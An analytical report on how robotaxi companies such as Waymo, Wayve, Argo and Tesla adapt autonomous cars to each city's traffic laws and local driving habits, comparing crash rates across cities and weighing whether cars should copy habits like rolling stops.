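A developer has to decide again in each new city which local habits its cars should copy, because the law, the road layout or drivers' habits may differ. Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, prepared for this by testing in several places at once. In 2021 it was running cars in Miami, Austin, Pittsburgh, Detroit, Palo Alto, Washington and Munich, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Every city's drivers have quirks*. Drivers in Palo Alto would often stop for a pedestrian with a toe over the kerb, but pedestrians in Pittsburgh or Chicago could not count on that even in a crosswalk. Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo, said its cars had to know about habits such as the Pittsburgh left, and that cars which drove unnaturally would make people mad.

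Argo planned to start each service on a "geonet", a small network of approved streets where its software was well adapted to the laws and driving habits, and then add more streets. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding the company in 2022, but robotaxi companies still start in small areas and expand.

### How a company enters a new city

Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps, so the company maps a new city's streets first. According to Waymo (2023), specialists then drive a small fleet by hand before letting the software drive while they supervise and note anything unusual about the place. Meanwhile, engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city. Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it compares the results with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics, refines the software where needed and then removes the specialists. The Robot Report noted that only employees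 could ride at first in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

Within the United States, Waymo now moves quickly from driverless operation to public service. It began driverless operation in Las Vegas and three other cities in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and opened Las Vegas to the public about ten weeks later. It had prepared its software for Denver's winters by driving in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. The company says that each new city has fewer local peculiarities to learn, but it does not list them or say how it decides that the cars have learned them.

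London and Tokyo, which have left-hand traffic and different traffic laws, are taking longer. In London, Waymo began on a closed course. Local professionals then drove tens of thousands of miles manually, and the company trained the software in a simulated London before letting it drive on real streets under supervision in spring 2026. Saskia Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, reports that the cars have to learn the city's sirens and emergency lights, because a steady or flashing light can mean different things in different cities. According to Eastern Eye, pedestrians at London's zebra crossings often rely on eye contact with the driver, which isn't possible with a robotaxi.

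Waymo intended to start with a few cars in a small part of London. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported that the company still had no permit by mid-September 2026, although it had scheduled commercial service for that month. Uber and the British company Wayve had already started a service in London, but with a human ready to take over, according to *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026).

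Waymo announced its Tokyo project in December 2024 and calls it a chance to adapt to left-hand traffic and new driving "nuances" (Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024)). Crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have supervised the cars for a year. If regulators approve, the partners hope to carry the public in 2027 and gradually expand to about 100 vehicles (Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*). Getting permits probably accounts for some of the extra time in both cities, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the driving is to learn.

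Wayve adapts less to each place. Its software doesn't use detailed maps, and in 2025 the company drove one version of it in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, without retraining. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities. This is good evidence that the software can cope with unfamiliar roads, but people supervised all 10,000 hours of driving, and Wayve didn't say how often they had to take over. That averages about 111 hours per city, far too little to measure a crash rate.

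Wayve uses local data when it wants more consistent performance. A chart in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* shows its software performing as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving. In Japan, the software drove on the first day but took three months to perform consistently, according to UKTN (2025). Wayve used its own measures to assess performance in both countries.

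### Do low crash rates carry over?

Two sources give crash rates by city. Waymo's hub compares injury crashes with its human benchmark up to June 2026. The insurance institute's study, by Teoh and colleagues, compares police-reportable crashes up to the end of 2024.

| City | Waymo's miles to June 2026 (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference on Waymo's hub | Difference in the institute's study |
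|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 3% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | Not covered |

On the hub, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in every city. In Atlanta, the newest of the five, their rate works out to about 7 crashes, compared with 56 at the benchmark rate, a gap too large to be chance. Serious injuries there are still too rare to compare. The cars had none, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time.

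The institute's Austin figure comes from two crashes in 0.555 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. The hub's Austin figure deserves much more weight because it comes from about 11 injury crashes over 38 times the distance. But it doesn't account for the school buses that Waymo's cars were passing in the same city.

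These percentages depend heavily on each city's benchmark, so San Francisco's larger reduction doesn't show that Waymo has learned its habits better than those of Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. Los Angeles and Atlanta have almost the same Waymo rate, but Atlanta shows a larger reduction because its benchmark is 2.6 times as high.

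San Francisco has the largest reduction on the hub and the smallest clear one in the institute's study. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the human crash rates were compiled. Police records for the San Francisco area contain about as many injury crashes per million miles as those for Phoenix (1.27 against 1.33), but only about half as many crashes of all kinds (2.40 against 4.63). More likely than not, fewer of San Francisco's minor crashes are recorded, though its drivers may also have fewer of them. Arizona's police reports cover crashes with at least $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco but a rate of 4.01 for all crashes, so local police practice or the streets themselves must matter too. If San Francisco's records had the same mix of minor and injury crashes as Phoenix's, the institute's reduction for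 San Francisco would be about 65% instead of 35%.

The two sources also cover different streets. The hub's injury benchmark for San Francisco is over five times the institute's human injury rate. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while the institute used the whole urban area. Drivers have more chances to collide on a mile of city streets with a junction at every block than on a mile of suburban road, even if they all drive the same way.

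Local norms could still be affecting these rates, but nobody can isolate their effect from city totals. A better test would compare how often other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars in each city with how often they rear-end human-driven cars on the same streets. Researchers could start with the crash types by city that Waymo's hub lets them download, but the hub doesn't yet cover the newest cities. By September 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities, and the hub gave figures for only five. Those figures also combine a city's first months with everything since, so they would hide an early period in which the cars were still learning.

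### Learning how local people drive

The most direct method is to record local drivers and train the software to imitate them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the main public recordings come from Singapore and a few American and European cities. Software trained on them may drive implausibly in the dense, mixed traffic of South Asian cities.

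Drivers in different places behave measurably differently at intersections. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) compared New York drivers with a group labelled ISR, presumably Israeli. With more space between the vehicles, the New Yorkers sped up towards the intersection, while the other group slowed down. A car that accelerated as New Yorkers do might surprise the second group. A developer that knew of this difference could adjust the car's behaviour with a single parameter.

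Driving software can perform badly when moved to a new city without adjustment. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving model trained only on Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. When the model was allowed to adjust itself during the test, the rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another, and it stayed well above Boston's in all three.

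In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt driving software to a new city without recordings of local drivers. They first trained the software to imitate drivers in Boston. They then built a simulator from a map of Singapore, its speed limits and its traffic density, and filled it with copies of the software. The copies trained by driving together, gaining a point for reaching their goal and losing three-quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty kept them from straying too far from the human driving they had learned in Boston.

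| Training | Reached the goal in Singapore | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitating Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Imitating Boston drivers, then practising on Singapore's map | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from staying on the road. Runs in which the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while runs with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. In the main tests, the software also controlled every other moving vehicle, so cars that had practised with copies of themselves were tested among copies too. Those tests can't show how the cars would handle traffic with a Singaporean driver. The researchers also got large gains in Pittsburgh, but the cars couldn't learn the Pittsburgh left from a map or from the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

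Changing sides of the road may be one of the easier problems. Software trained to imitate Singapore's drivers kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on, but practice on Boston's map corrected this. *TerraZero* (2026) describes software that learned entirely by practice, without human recordings. A version trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and a version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. A map shows which way each lane runs, so software that follows the lanes will drive on the correct side without learning anything about local drivers.

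Another approach is to give a language model the local rules. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes LLaDA, which uses the local driver handbook to adapt its driving instructions. *DriveMCP* (2026) presents a driver-assistance system with separate packs of rules for Germany and Britain. For each question, it retrieves the relevant rules for that country, and engineers can add another country without retraining it. It also records which version of the rules it used, so an investigator could check its advice later.

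These systems are well suited to written law, but they can mislead a car about habits. For example, a car that relied on Britain's Highway Code would misread a driver who flashed her headlights to let it go first. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tests whether models know how to handle 13 kinds of situation, such as turning on red, in which countries differ in their laws, road layouts or how strictly people comply. But it sorts the answers by country, so it would miss a habit specific to one city. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, found that most evidence for planning with language models still comes from simulation, and that nobody has settled whether the models are fast and reliable enough for live driving.

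A car can also avoid collisions in a new place without having learned its norms. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) moved a simulated pedestrian into traffic with more cooperative yielding habits. The pedestrian was already at low risk of being hit there, but it began to cross differently only after further training. A developer that checked only for collisions would have seen no reason to train it further.

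### Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's assertiveness

Developers have to decide whether a car should copy a local habit, and some habits are illegal. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving Beta software, a driver-assistance system used with a human at the wheel, could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the software rolled only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and only where every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and disabled it with a software update after meeting the agency. The recall showed that NHTSA would not accept a deliberate rolling stop, but it produced no evidence of whether these stops were more or less dangerous than full ones.

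More recently, Waymo has moved towards local habits. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick defends this by saying that the rules conflict, since drivers must not cross the line or obstruct traffic.

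Bindley also describes a Waymo car that left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. This looks much like the "piggybacking" that Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found other drivers accept. Other incidents are harder to defend as local courtesy. One car made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers, and another began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. A resident had heard of a Waymo car making a California stop, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

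No measurement of how the change affected safety is available. The hub's San Francisco rate combines miles from before and after the change, and Waymo introduced the new behaviour through regular software updates, so no single date separates the two periods. Waymo could measure the effect using its own records of which software each car was running.

### Blending in or obeying the law

The first argument for blending in is that the driver behind is safest when the car ahead does what she expects. Timid cars may also prompt other drivers to take risks, such as the close cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues recorded ahead of Waymo cars. A robotaxi that waits behind a delivery truck for several minutes makes everyone behind it find their own way round.

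Supporters of strict compliance can reply that a local habit often endangers people who don't share it, such as a child or visitor who may know only the official rule. A mistake also spreads much further through a fleet than it would with one driver. In the case of Waymo's school-bus defect, a single update affected about 3,000 cars. If a company may choose which laws its cars ignore, neither the police nor the public can tell whether a violation was a fault or a decision. Cars that copy rolling stops also help preserve the habit, which could change if enough cars stopped fully and other drivers learned to expect it.

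A middle position is to adapt to local customs without reinforcing dangerous ones. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) makes designers responsible for accounting for customs such as who yields, and regulators responsible for ensuring that this doesn't undermine the law. The position needs a stricter test to be usable. A car could copy an unlawful habit only if other people would be in danger otherwise and no lawful manoeuvre would protect them. A car should always predict local habits, whether or not it copies them.

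Speeding is mostly not a habit worth copying. Blending in on many American highways would mean driving 10 to 15 mph over the limit, which removes the difference in speed that makes a law-abiding car a hazard. But the extra speed makes it harder to stop in an emergency. In the distance a car needs to stop from 45 mph, one braking equally hard from 55 mph would still be going at √(55² − 45²), or about 32 mph. A car that keeps to the limit can stay in the slow lane or take another road, and drivers coming up behind it usually have many seconds to react. Merging is the strongest argument for going faster. If a car joins 15 mph slower than the traffic and 30 m ahead of the next vehicle, that driver has about four and a half seconds before the gap closes. Even then, the merging car could usually wait for a longer gap. On local streets like those around Ann Arbor, where average speeds are close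 to the limit, a car that copied its neighbours would hardly speed.

The arguments for and against rolling stops are more evenly balanced than they seem, because both rolling and stopping fully carry small risks. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes firmly stops within about half a metre once it responds, so Tesla's feature would have been dangerous mainly when the software had failed to detect somebody. A full stop gives the software more time to detect people. It also exposes the driver behind to a low-speed collision, but the car can make that less likely by slowing early and steadily. A rolling stop puts the risk on pedestrians, who have no protection in a collision. The car should therefore stop under both strict compliance and the middle position, and the case for blending in rests mainly on convenience.

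How an autonomous car should handle the Pittsburgh left depends on whether it is going straight or turning left. If it is going straight, it should expect the oncoming driver to turn first and let her, which is lawful and takes only a second or two. All three positions can accept that. If the car is turning left, following the local habit would mean turning as soon as the light changes. In the coordination game, that is worthwhile only if the oncoming driver is almost certain to wait, and she may be a visitor who doesn't know the custom. The car should wait, since nobody's safety depends on it turning first.

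Strict compliance could create a smaller problem here. If an oncoming local driver holds back to let the car turn, and the car waits for her, both sit at a green light while the drivers behind them expect them to move. Once she has clearly stayed put, the car can turn without taking her right of way. It would need to distinguish a driver who is waiting for it from one who is just slow to notice the light.
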